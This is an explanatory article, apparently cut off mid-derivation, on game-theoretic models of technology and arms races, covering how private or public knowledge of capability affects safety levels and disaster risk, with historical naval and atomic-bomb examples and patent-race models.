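# Signalling, Bluffing and Private Information About Capability in Technology and Arms Races

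## Races, leads and what rivals know of each other

Game theory studies technology and arms races as contests in which each competitor's best move depends on how capable its rivals are. The competitors may be states seeking a new weapon, firms seeking a patent, or laboratories developing artificial intelligence. They seldom know for certain how far their rivals have got, and each may gain by revealing, hiding or exaggerating its own progress.

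At any moment, the competitor with the higher capability is the *leader* and the other is the *laggard*. If the leader is at level x and the laggard is at level y, the *capability gap* between them is Δ = x − y. The laggard may still win the race by luck, or by taking risks that the leader declines to take.

### More weapons and new weapons

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Huntington defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The rivals must be reacting to each other. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s with no apparent regard to any other power, so Huntington did not count this as a race.

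In a *quantitative* race each side adds more of the forces it already has, as France and Germany did with their armies between 1871 and 1914. In a *qualitative* race one side replaces its forces with a new and more effective kind. Britain and France had a qualitative naval race in the 1850s. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line to France's 45. France then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. Britain still had many more sailing ships, but they no longer determined which navy was stronger.

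The recent models concern extreme qualitative races. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes states competing to be first with a powerful technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon, that could itself cause a disaster for everyone. Each state can reduce that risk by taking more care, but this slows it down. A state's *safety level* is the probability that the technology works without disaster if that state wins. The physicist Edward Teller faced the trade-off between speed and safety during the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. He feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but some of the worry lasted until the first bomb had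 gone off.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assign a competitor a payoff of 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − e for a rival's safe victory. Here e is *enmity*, which ranges from 0, where a competitor does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Decisiveness*, or m, measures how reliably the better performer wins, with luck deciding the outcome at low values.

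Huntington was concerned with war, and judged that the more quantitative a race was, the more likely it was to end in war, so a qualitative race looked comparatively safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues study accidents in building and using the technology instead, and for these the qualitative race is more dangerous. Findings about one sort of race therefore need checking before being applied to the other. In the models of ordinary build-ups that Emery-Xu and colleagues review, better information about a rival's arms tends to reduce risk, but in a technology race it can also increase risk.

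### What rivals may be unsure of

A competitor can be unsure of its rival's capability, its rival's intentions, or the technology itself. All three came up in the race for the atomic bomb, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount it. American officials did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Intentions were less in doubt. The United States wanted to prevent a German victory, and would presumably have taken smaller risks had the other builder been Britain. Nobody knew at first how hard the bomb would be to build, and estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 it needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Spying can reveal how capable a rival is, but it cannot resolve technical questions that the rival has not answered either.

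Huntington argued that a government must know something about the other side's capability before it can race, because it cannot match forces it has not heard of. That knowledge is often wrong. In 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, and the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs, so each side thought it was behind, although the two agreed about the armies of third countries.

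What each competitor knows about the other's knowledge also matters. Suppose that laboratories A and B are racing and that each is either advanced or basic. Under *private information*, each knows its own level and can only assign a probability, say one half, to the other being advanced. If each secretly steals the other's test results, each knows both levels but wrongly assumes that its rival is still guessing, and plans accordingly. If instead both laboratories publish their results at the same conference, they have *public information*, meaning that each knows both levels, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end.

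The thefts produce mutual knowledge and the conference produces common knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses those terms. In its example, every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late but may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, they all learn that the others know it too.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

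To predict what competitors will do, game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and showed that an equilibrium always exists. Even so, it is a limited guide to behaviour. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no process of adjustment meeting a few modest conditions will bring players to their Nash equilibria in every game. An equilibrium describes competitors whose expectations of each other have settled, and real rivals may not have reached that point.

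Private information adds a difficulty because laboratory A cannot work out its best reply to B without knowing how capable B is. The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, introduced the method theorists still use to handle this. A player's private information is called its *type*, which in a race is usually its capability. The model assumes that chance draws every player's type at the start from a distribution they all know, and that each player sees only its own type. A strategy then specifies what a player would do for each type it might have been. Even if A is advanced, its strategy must include what it would do if it were basic, because B does not know A's type and must allow for both.

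In a *Bayesian equilibrium* each type's action is best given its beliefs about the others' types and given what those types would do. For two players i and j, with capability x, plan s\* and payoff u:

s\*ᵢ(xᵢ) maximises E[uᵢ | xᵢ, s\*ⱼ], for every possible xᵢ

The E stands for the average over all the types that the rival might be, weighted by how likely player i thinks each one.

Those weights change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the new ones. If B sees A hold a public demonstration, B's belief that A is advanced becomes

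P(advanced | demonstration) = P(demonstration | advanced) × P(advanced) / P(demonstration)

Suppose B initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced, and that an advanced laboratory would hold such a demonstration 80 per cent of the time and a basic one 20 per cent. If B sees a demonstration, its estimate rises to 80 per cent. If the day passes without one, the estimate falls to 20 per cent, because the absence of a demonstration is also evidence. But if a basic laboratory would hold a demonstration just as often as an advanced one, B's estimate stays at 50 per cent whatever it sees.

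### How knowing more can leave everyone worse off

Free information cannot hurt a person who decides alone, since they can always ignore it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) traces the exact theory of this to David Blackwell's 1953 work. It also retells a card game example that shows how the rule fails with two players.

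A card is red or black with equal chance. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then Player 2 names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Player 2 does best to name the colour that Player 1 did not, and each can expect $3. Now let both see the card beforehand. The payoffs in dollars, with Player 1's given first, are these:

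| | Player 2 names the true colour | Player 2 names the false colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names the true colour** | 2, 2 | 6, 0 |
| **Player 1 names the false colour** | 0, 6 | 2, 2 |

Each player earns more by naming the true colour, getting $2 rather than $0 if the other also names it and $6 rather than $2 if the other doesn't. So both name it, and each gets $2. Seeing the card has cost each of them a dollar. They would gladly agree to forget what they saw, but neither could trust the other to keep to the agreement.

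The payoffs also depend on who sees the card and whether the other player knows. If only Player 1 peeks and Player 2 suspects nothing, Player 2 names the opposite colour as usual and Player 1 gets $6 every time. If Player 2 knows about the peek, Player 2 copies Player 1's answer and both get $2. Compared with not peeking, Player 1 therefore gains $3 if the peek is secret and loses $1 if Player 2 knows about it. If only Player 2 sees the card, Player 2 averages $4 and Player 1 averages $1.

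Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, found examples of almost every pattern of gain and loss from information. It may help both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who does not, or it may harm both. They concluded that the effect depends on what the players know about each other's knowledge. Wolpert, Olbrich and Jost (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that where moving first is an advantage, the second mover is worse off for having seen the first move.

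In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that Thomas Schelling drew attention to the negative value of information in 1960. They add an example in which the hidden fact is capability. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker, who cannot tell which, chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. Under the assumed payoffs, the attacker's best choice is the minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2 whether strong or weak.

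They then add an AI adviser that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and acts in the defender's interest. When the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker holds off, and the defender gets 3. But this means that silence now reveals weakness. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's belief that a silent defender is weak rises from one half to certainty, so the attacker launches the major attack and the defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, compared with 2 without the adviser. The adviser could prevent this loss by credibly committing in advance to stay silent, but it can't make that commitment because speaking up benefits the defender whenever the defender is strong.

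People seem to understand, without working through the algebra, that refusing information can help them. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) paired their subjects and offered to tell each one, for free, which of two games they were about to play. The other player learned whether they had accepted. The subjects recognised that openly declining could lead the other player to cooperate more.

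None of this shows that ignorance is generally safer. Players in a Bayesian equilibrium often do worse than they would if fully informed, according to *Epistemic Game Theory* (2018) in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that more information cannot hurt the player who has it in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss; Bassan and colleagues add the condition that the players hold common beliefs. A race for a dangerous technology is not zero-sum, because a disaster leaves both sides with nothing. Whether openness helps or harms in such a race depends on the payoffs, so it has to be worked out for each race.

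### Two questions about a lead

A laggard that believes its rival is ahead may slacken or press harder, and Huntington's naval history contains both responses. France launched the steam warship *Napoléon* in 1850, and Britain answered with the *Agamemnon* two years later. France then turned to ironclads, and in May 1861 had fifteen built or building to Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain had nineteen and France thirteen. France then gave up any serious challenge to the old ratio of three British ships to two French, which Britain had shown it was willing and able to keep. Any theory of races must account for both responses. The stakes rise when competitors can trade safety for speed, because a laggard may then press harder by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents an early model of this kind of race, found that knowledge of capabilities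 can raise the risk of disaster.

The other question is whether rivals will believe a leader's claims about its capability. In 1909 the British government suspected Germany of exceeding its announced naval programme and built four extra Dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, in response to a threat that turned out not to exist. In the 1930s Stanley Baldwin's government was reluctant to believe reports of a real German air build-up, and British rearmament was seriously delayed. One difficulty is that politicians and agencies, as Huntington observed, tend to believe estimates that support policies they already favour. Another is that some claims carry no information. If a basic laboratory would make a boast as readily as an advanced one, then by Bayes' rule the boast should not change anyone's estimate of the laboratory's capability. Game theorists call a claim *cheap talk* if making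 it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. A *costly signal*, by contrast, is an action that conveys information because one type of sender gives up less or gains more by taking it than another.

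## How knowledge of capability changes risk in a one-shot race

The effect of a leader's claim on a race depends on what its rivals would do if they believed it. Armstrong and colleagues studied this by comparing races that differ only in what the teams know. Each team knows only its own capability (private information), every team's capability (public information), or no team's capability, not even its own. All teams choose once, at the same time, and the race then ends.

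Chance first gives each of n teams a capability x, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = x − s

The team with the highest score builds the technology, and only that team's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

Full safety sets a team back as much as losing one unit of capability, so μ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. If μ is 0.5 and the strongest possible team takes every precaution, the weakest possible team can still beat it by giving up slightly more than half of its own precautions. If μ is 10, giving up all of them closes only a tenth of the gap between the two teams.

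Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity, e, depends on the technology as well as on hostility. Two bitter enemies developing the next fighter jet may have a low e, because losing that race changes little. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

All the results come from weighing one small change. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Where it would have won anyway, it is now ε less likely to succeed. In return it wins a few races that it would have lost. Since a rival's safe victory has a payoff of 1 − e, winning at safety s, rather than letting a rival win at the same s, is worth

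s − (1 − e)s = es

In equilibrium the expected gain from the cut equals the expected loss.

### No team knows any capability

Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities have no reason to behave differently, so both choose the same s and each wins half the time. A cut of ε therefore costs ε/2. It wins the team those races in which its rival was ahead by less than ε, and these have a probability of about ε/μ. Setting es × ε/μ equal to ε/2 gives

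s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

With n teams, n replaces the 2 in the formula, so safety falls as the number of competitors rises. At μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half.

### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own x can match its precautions to its prospects. Suppose that both teams choose safety in proportion to capability, s = ax, and look for the a that makes this an equilibrium. A team at x wins when its rival is weaker, which has probability x/μ, so a cut of ε costs ε × x/μ. The rival's score is (1 − a)y, which means that the cut overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − a) more capable. It wins those races with probability ε/((1 − a)μ), and each is worth e × ax. The two sides balance when a = 1/(1 + e), so

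s(x) = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1

With n teams the denominator is 1 + e(n − 1).

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. At μ = 1 and e = 1, a team with capability 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. Strong teams do not make up for this, since even the strongest chooses 0.5, the level every team chose when it knew nothing. This is because stronger teams give up more capability for safety, which bunches the scores together. At e = 1 the scores spread over only half the range that the capabilities do, so a given cut in safety overtakes twice as many rivals. Learning their own capabilities is the only change for the teams, and it raises the risk of disaster from 0.50 to 0.67.

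A leader's announcement could have this effect without revealing who is ahead. If a laboratory shows that a method works, its rivals learn how promising their own work on that method is. In this model, such news makes the race more dangerous because weak teams learn that they are weak.

### Every team knows every capability

With public information, each team can see the capability gap Δ. Consider a leader at safety s. The laggard can match the leader's score by choosing safety s − Δ, and can win by going just below that. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gains by undercutting when

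s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader can still win if it takes precautions only up to a level of Δ/e. If Δ/e is 1 or more, it can take every precaution.

Suppose e = 0.5 and the capability gap Δ is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it gets when the leader wins. If the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard would have to drop below 0.2 to win, and it already gets 0.2 by losing. In equilibrium the laggard's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, here 0.2, which gives it the same score as the leader, and the model awards ties to the leader. The laggard loses, but the leader can't choose a higher safety level without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it.

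When e is below 1, there are also riskier equilibria, in which the laggard cuts its safety even further and the leader has to follow. Δ/e is still the natural equilibrium to study, because Emery-Xu and colleagues show that adding luck to the race leaves a single equilibrium, which approaches Δ/e as the luck disappears.

Whether openness helps a particular pair now depends on how far apart they are. With private information the winner's safety level is x/(1 + e), and with public information it is Δ/e. Leaving aside the maximum of 1, public information is safer when

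Δ > ex/(1 + e)

At e = 1, this means the laggard must have less than half the leader's capability. A leader with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4 when capabilities are private. If both capabilities become known and the laggard's is 0.2, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. If the laggard's is 0.6, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2. Disclosure by the same leader can therefore make the race safer or much more dangerous, and the leader may not know which until it learns its rival's capability.

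### Three worked races

Averaging over all the pairs that chance might produce gives the overall risk of disaster. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues are:

| What teams know | Risk of disaster | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(2e) | μ < 2e (otherwise 0) |
| Own capability | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) | μ < 1 + e |
| Own capability | (1 + e)²/(3μ²) | μ ≥ 1 + e |
| All capabilities | 1 − μ/(3e) | μ < e |
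| All capabilities | 1 − μ/(3e) + (μ − e)³/(3eμ²) | μ ≥ e |

Three choices of μ and e show how the order can change:

| μ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In the two-team race with μ = 1 and e = 1, private and public information are equally dangerous. With private information, the stronger team devotes half its capability to safety. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3. With public information, the leader's safety level equals the gap between the teams, which also averages 1/3. At e = 1 the race is mathematically equivalent to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid, with capability as the value of the item, the score as the bid and safety as the profit. The winner's average profit in that auction is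 the same whether or not the bidders know each other's valuations.

Doubling μ breaks the tie and makes private information safer. The average gap is now 2/3, which would give the same average safety as private information if safety had no upper limit. But safety cannot exceed 1, so any part of a gap beyond 1 adds nothing, and a quarter of the pairs have a gap that large. Their extra lead therefore can't offset the low safety of the nearly level pairs, whose leaders still take almost no precautions.

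At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, public information is safer than private information. A laggard that doesn't much mind losing will let a known leader win unless it can overtake by giving up only a little safety. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 2Δ, which averages 1/3. With private information, the winner sets its safety level at two thirds of its capability. This averages only 0.22, because both teams' capabilities are drawn from a low range and neither team knows how little threat the other poses.

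With private information, the danger is that a weak team wins, which happens only if every team is weak. With public information, the danger is that the teams are close in capability. For two teams, the probability that both are weak falls as 1/μ², while the probability that they are close falls only as 1/μ. Public information is therefore far more dangerous when μ is large, meaning that capability matters a great deal. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the formulas give a risk of about 0.01 with private information and 0.10 with public information.

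Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information. In line with the table, they advise teams to share more when capability and enmity are both low, and to guard what they know when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that may be needed for any agreement to slow down.

The exact crossover needs some care, because the condition in the published article by Emery-Xu and colleagues contains an error. In their version, public information is riskier in a race without luck when μ exceeds ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e). At e = 1 that would put the crossover at μ = 3, yet public information is already riskier at μ = 2, by 0.42 to 0.33. Comparing the formulas directly gives a square in place of the cube:

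μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

This private-information formula applies only where μ is at least 1 + e. At e = 0.5, it gives a crossover at μ of about 1.67. At e = 0.9, the crossover is below that range, and the other private-information formula gives a value of about 1.44. At e = 1, private and public information are equally risky up to μ = 1, and public information is riskier above that.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when there is no information or public information about capability. With private information, it can raise or lower the risk. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72. At μ = 4 it lowers the risk slightly, from 0.047 to 0.040, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. With public information, the same change at μ = 4 raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.27, because five teams are more likely to include a close second.

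### Lowering enmity

The technology largely determines μ, but competitors can reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) analysed a more specific proposal, under which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Losing the race then harms a firm less, because some of the winner's profit goes to causes the losing firm also values.

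If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and d is the enmity they feel towards the chosen causes, the pledge multiplies their effective enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Suppose e = 0.8 and the gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety level is 0.375. If both firms pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.4, effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises to 0.6. The leader keeps less of the prize but is more likely to receive it, and its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.48. The laggard's payoff rises from 0.075 to 0.24.

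Bova and colleagues found that firms rarely want to abandon such a pledge once everyone's capability becomes public. A leader that plans to reveal its position could therefore reduce the danger by securing the pledge first. This assumes that the winner honours the pledge, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the technology might make a firm powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### Adding luck

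In the race described so far, the team with the higher score wins for certain, even if it leads by only a millionth. This makes near-ties extremely dangerous, because the slightest cut in safety can decide the winner. Real research is less predictable. In a summary of their work for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor. Enrico Fermi was the first to use it, although Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, had already discovered that it would work but failed to apply it.

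Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the weaker performer win sometimes. If k stands for a state's score, x − s, then the chance that state i beats state j is

P(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ))

where m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 65 per cent chance of winning at m = 6 and an 88 per cent chance at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

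Two states that know they are exactly equal show what luck does. A cut of ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, each extra win is worth es, and the cost is ε/2 because the state wins half the time anyway. So

s = 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1

At e = 0.9, equal rivals take no precautions when luck plays no part. As m falls and luck matters more, cutting corners becomes a poor way to win, so they choose a safety level of 0.28 at m = 8 and 0.44 at m = 5, and take every precaution at m = 2.

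Luck also reduces risk when states know nothing about their capabilities. Let F be the distribution function of a state's capability after adding luck, so F(μ) − F(0) is the probability that this total lies between 0 and μ. Equilibrium safety is then μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]). More luck moves more of the distribution outside that range, which raises safety. At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the risk is 0.20 without luck and about 0.05 at m = 6.

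For their main claim, Emery-Xu and colleagues compare private and public information at μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, where the two are almost equally risky without luck (about 0.49 on their graph). With luck, they find that public information is riskier when m is above about 6, and private information is riskier below that. They argue that the near-ties that make public information dangerous are also where luck has the strongest effect, so rivals who know they are close raise their safety quickly as m falls. Under private information, safety rises more slowly because states don't know whether they are in a near-tie.

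However, the formula behind the private-information result leaves out the safety levels that the two states choose. It sets the chance that a state of capability x wins to F(x), which depends only on capability and luck. In the contest function above, luck acts on the difference in scores. Stronger states spend more on safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities. Luck therefore decides more races than F(x) implies, and a state gains less by cutting corners. At m = 4, the published formula gives a risk of about 0.36 under private information, compared with 0.31 under public information. Solving the model numerically, with each state's safety level the best reply to its rival's under the contest function itself, lowers the private-information risk to about 0.23. Private information is therefore still safer at these values, and the published reversal does not hold.

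The model therefore gives good reason to think that luck makes races safer, but not that luck strengthens the case for openness. Openness is clearly safer only when capability and enmity are both low, and that result does not depend on luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues draw some evidence about luck from the history of the atomic bomb. Scientists in several countries published important findings on fission while estimates of the uranium needed still varied enormously. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American government could forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready. It was spending heavily and paying less attention to safety. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity. According to the forum summary, leading AI laboratories published capability results while continuing to invest in safety, contrary to the prediction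 for a race without luck. Either luck or low enmity between the laboratories could explain this.

An announcement may change beliefs about m as well as about capability. A leader that says the remaining steps are clear and need only more resources encourages rivals to think that small advantages will be decisive. If they believe this, they will cut safety even if they learn nothing new about the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against hype about rapid and certain progress. A leader that reports a result along with its remaining doubts about the next step gives rivals less reason to cut safety.

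### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far only the winner's precautions have mattered. But a state that ends up losing may have run dangerous tests along the way, or may go on to build the technology later. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the two:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

γ ranges from 1, where only the winner matters, to 0.5, where the winner and loser matter equally. When nobody knows any capability, equilibrium safety is the earlier figure multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). At μ = 1 and e = 1 without luck, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk of disaster from 0.50 to 0.75.

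The cause is a familiar problem with shared goods such as clean air. Each state still bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but now gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer of them. When enmity is below 1, however, weak states now have a reason to be careful even if they expect to lose, because their own carelessness could spoil a rival's victory that they would partly welcome. The most reckless states are then the moderately strong ones, which are also more likely to win. This finding comes from the private-information case and uses the same F(x) as before, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In simulations with public information, at μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the risk also rises steadily as the loser's share grows.

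This weakens one argument for announcing a lead, which is that a laggard who sees a wide gap will stop being a danger. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the laggard's carelessness does no harm once it has lost. But if the loser can cause one too, the announcement helps only to the extent that the laggard slows down or takes more care. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable competitors when losers can also cause disasters, and encourage safety knowledge to spread.

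### How far the assumptions hold

The model's safest case, in which laboratories do not know even their own capability, is the hardest to find in practice, because a laboratory usually has some idea of how good it is. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption in 2013 by saying that AI developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there, and so did not really know their capability. That was reasonable for a field without an agreed path, but it fits less well once developers can measure their systems on common tests and see steady returns from known methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower limit on what states know, and regard private information as more realistic. If so, the useful comparison is between private and public information, and a policy of secrecy could not achieve the very low risks in the no-information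 column.

The model also fixes capability before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are too short for states to expand their budgets much. This is a serious limitation for a race lasting years, because a laggard that learns of a wide gap may invest more, copy the leader or drop out, and the model allows none of these. Its conclusion that a wider gap is always safer may not hold if these responses were allowed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues (2021) in which a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

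Recent work lets the competitors' positions change over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal progress becomes visible to others only when it later deploys the result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A one-shot race cannot capture this effect of secrecy, because competitors who choose only once have no agreement to maintain. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. That agrees with the model's prediction that the laggard takes more risk. But a setback in the experiment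 hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so it does not test how people behave when one competitor's recklessness endangers everyone.

The outcome depends on the assumption that everyone moves at once. With public information, a gap of 0.25 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.5, and the payoffs are 0.5 for the leader and 0.25 for the laggard. If the laggard instead moves first and visibly binds itself to a safety level of 0.8, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Disaster becomes impossible, and both payoffs double, to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard. If the leader binds itself first, nothing improves, because the laggard would undercut any safety level above 0.5. The more useful announcement in this race would therefore be one from the laggard about its precautions, if the leader could verify it.

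Finally, the model's assumptions fix what the teams know, but a real leader chooses what to reveal, so its silence is also evidence, as it was for the defender with the AI adviser. Promises raise the same difficulty. Bova and colleagues did not analyse a Windfall Clause agreed under private information, because rivals could infer something about a firm's capability from its willingness to sign.

An announcement by one side does not produce public information in the model's sense. If only the leader publishes, the laggard learns the gap, but the leader still has to guess it and so cannot set its safety to Δ/e. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues solve that case. Their results apply most directly to arrangements that reveal both sides at once, such as mutual inspections or a common test with published scores. Such arrangements should reduce the risk when they are likely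 to show a wide gap between the rivals, and increase it when they are likely to show a narrow gap between hostile rivals.

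## How a laggard responds to a visible lead

In a one-shot race, a competitor that learns it is behind can only choose how much care to take. In a longer race, it can also work harder, slow down or leave, and it can change course as the gap changes. Economists have studied these choices mainly in patent races, where firms compete to be first with an invention and the winner takes most or all of the reward. Their standard models assume that each firm sees its rival's progress as it happens.

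### When a small lead ends the race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked how large a lead has to be before the rival gives up. In their first model, one firm starts slightly earlier than the other, and any lead is enough. A firm's chance of making the discovery on a given day rises with the time it has already spent on the research, so the work loses money at first and pays later. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if two firms both carried on until one succeeded, each would expect a loss.

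Suppose both continue for a while. The leader has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival that never drops out. The laggard still expects a loss from continuing then, so it drops out. The leader can foresee this and will not drop out just before that point, which gives the laggard a reason to drop out a little sooner. The same reasoning applies at every earlier moment, so the laggard does best not to start, a result economists call *preemption*.

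The laggard leaves the race even though it could win by luck, and even if its chance is almost as good as the leader's. It leaves because the leader gains experience just as fast, so the laggard can never become the favourite. The result also assumes that neither firm can commit in advance. If the laggard could commit to continuing whatever happened, the leader would leave instead.

A lead of this kind also reduces the competitive pressure on the leader. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition otherwise affects the winner only in the first stage.

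### How a laggard can stay in

Preemption fails once the laggard can overtake the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call *leapfrogging*. This can happen when firms need a preliminary discovery before they can start on the final product. The less experienced firm may happen to make that discovery first and take the lead, and its rival may then quit. The laggard can therefore have good reason to stay in a race that has room for only one firm.

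The naval race between Britain and France fits this account fairly well. France kept competing while a new type of ship, the ironclad, offered a way to get ahead, and gave up after Britain overtook it in ironclads too.

Poor monitoring also keeps a laggard in the race. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm must complete a fixed number of steps. It sees where its rival stood at the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now. Suppose the prize is 10, and that in each period a firm can stand still, take one step at a cost of 1, or sprint two steps at a cost of 3. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more steps wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

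A laggard two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace. Firms that are level near the finish both sprint. When the gap is one step, each firm does worse if its rival can predict its move. Suppose the leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If the laggard knew the leader would take a single step, it would sprint, draw level and gain 10/2 − 3 = 2 on average. If it knew the leader would sprint, it would quit, and the leader would have paid for a sprint it did not need.

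In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomise. The leader sprints 40 per cent of the time, which is just enough to reduce the laggard's expected gain from sprinting to zero. The laggard also sprints 40 per cent of the time and otherwise quits, so it wins the race 12 per cent of the time. The leader's expected payoff is 7, whereas each firm would expect 2 if they were level with one step to go.

When the prize rises from 10 to 14, the leader sprints more often (57 per cent of the time) and the laggard less often (29 per cent). Fudenberg and colleagues' equations imply that this increase lowers the laggard's expected effort, although they state that a larger prize raises it. Their statement is true when the larger prize stops the laggard from quitting the race.

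The detection lag in this model is one period. If firms check on each other twice as often, a laggard competes only when it is no more than half a step behind. As the detection lag shrinks towards zero, preemption returns and even the smallest lead ends the race. Better monitoring therefore makes a patent race less competitive, because the leader can respond to any attempt to catch up before it succeeds.

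### A race with two breakthroughs

Those models show when a laggard quits, but they allow it only a few levels of effort. Firms choose how hard to work in Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (a 1985 working paper, published as an article in 1987) and Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In the simplest version, a firm needs two breakthroughs to win a prize of 1, and everyone learns of each breakthrough immediately. A firm's effort h is its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time and costs h²/2 per unit of time. Firms do not discount the future.

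Let g be the rival's effort. If V₁ is what the firm's position will be worth after its own next breakthrough, and V₂ what it will be worth after its rival's, its present position is worth

V = (h × V₁ + g × V₂ − h²/2) / (h + g)

A little more effort costs h and brings a gain of V₁ − V, so the firm chooses

h = V₁ − V

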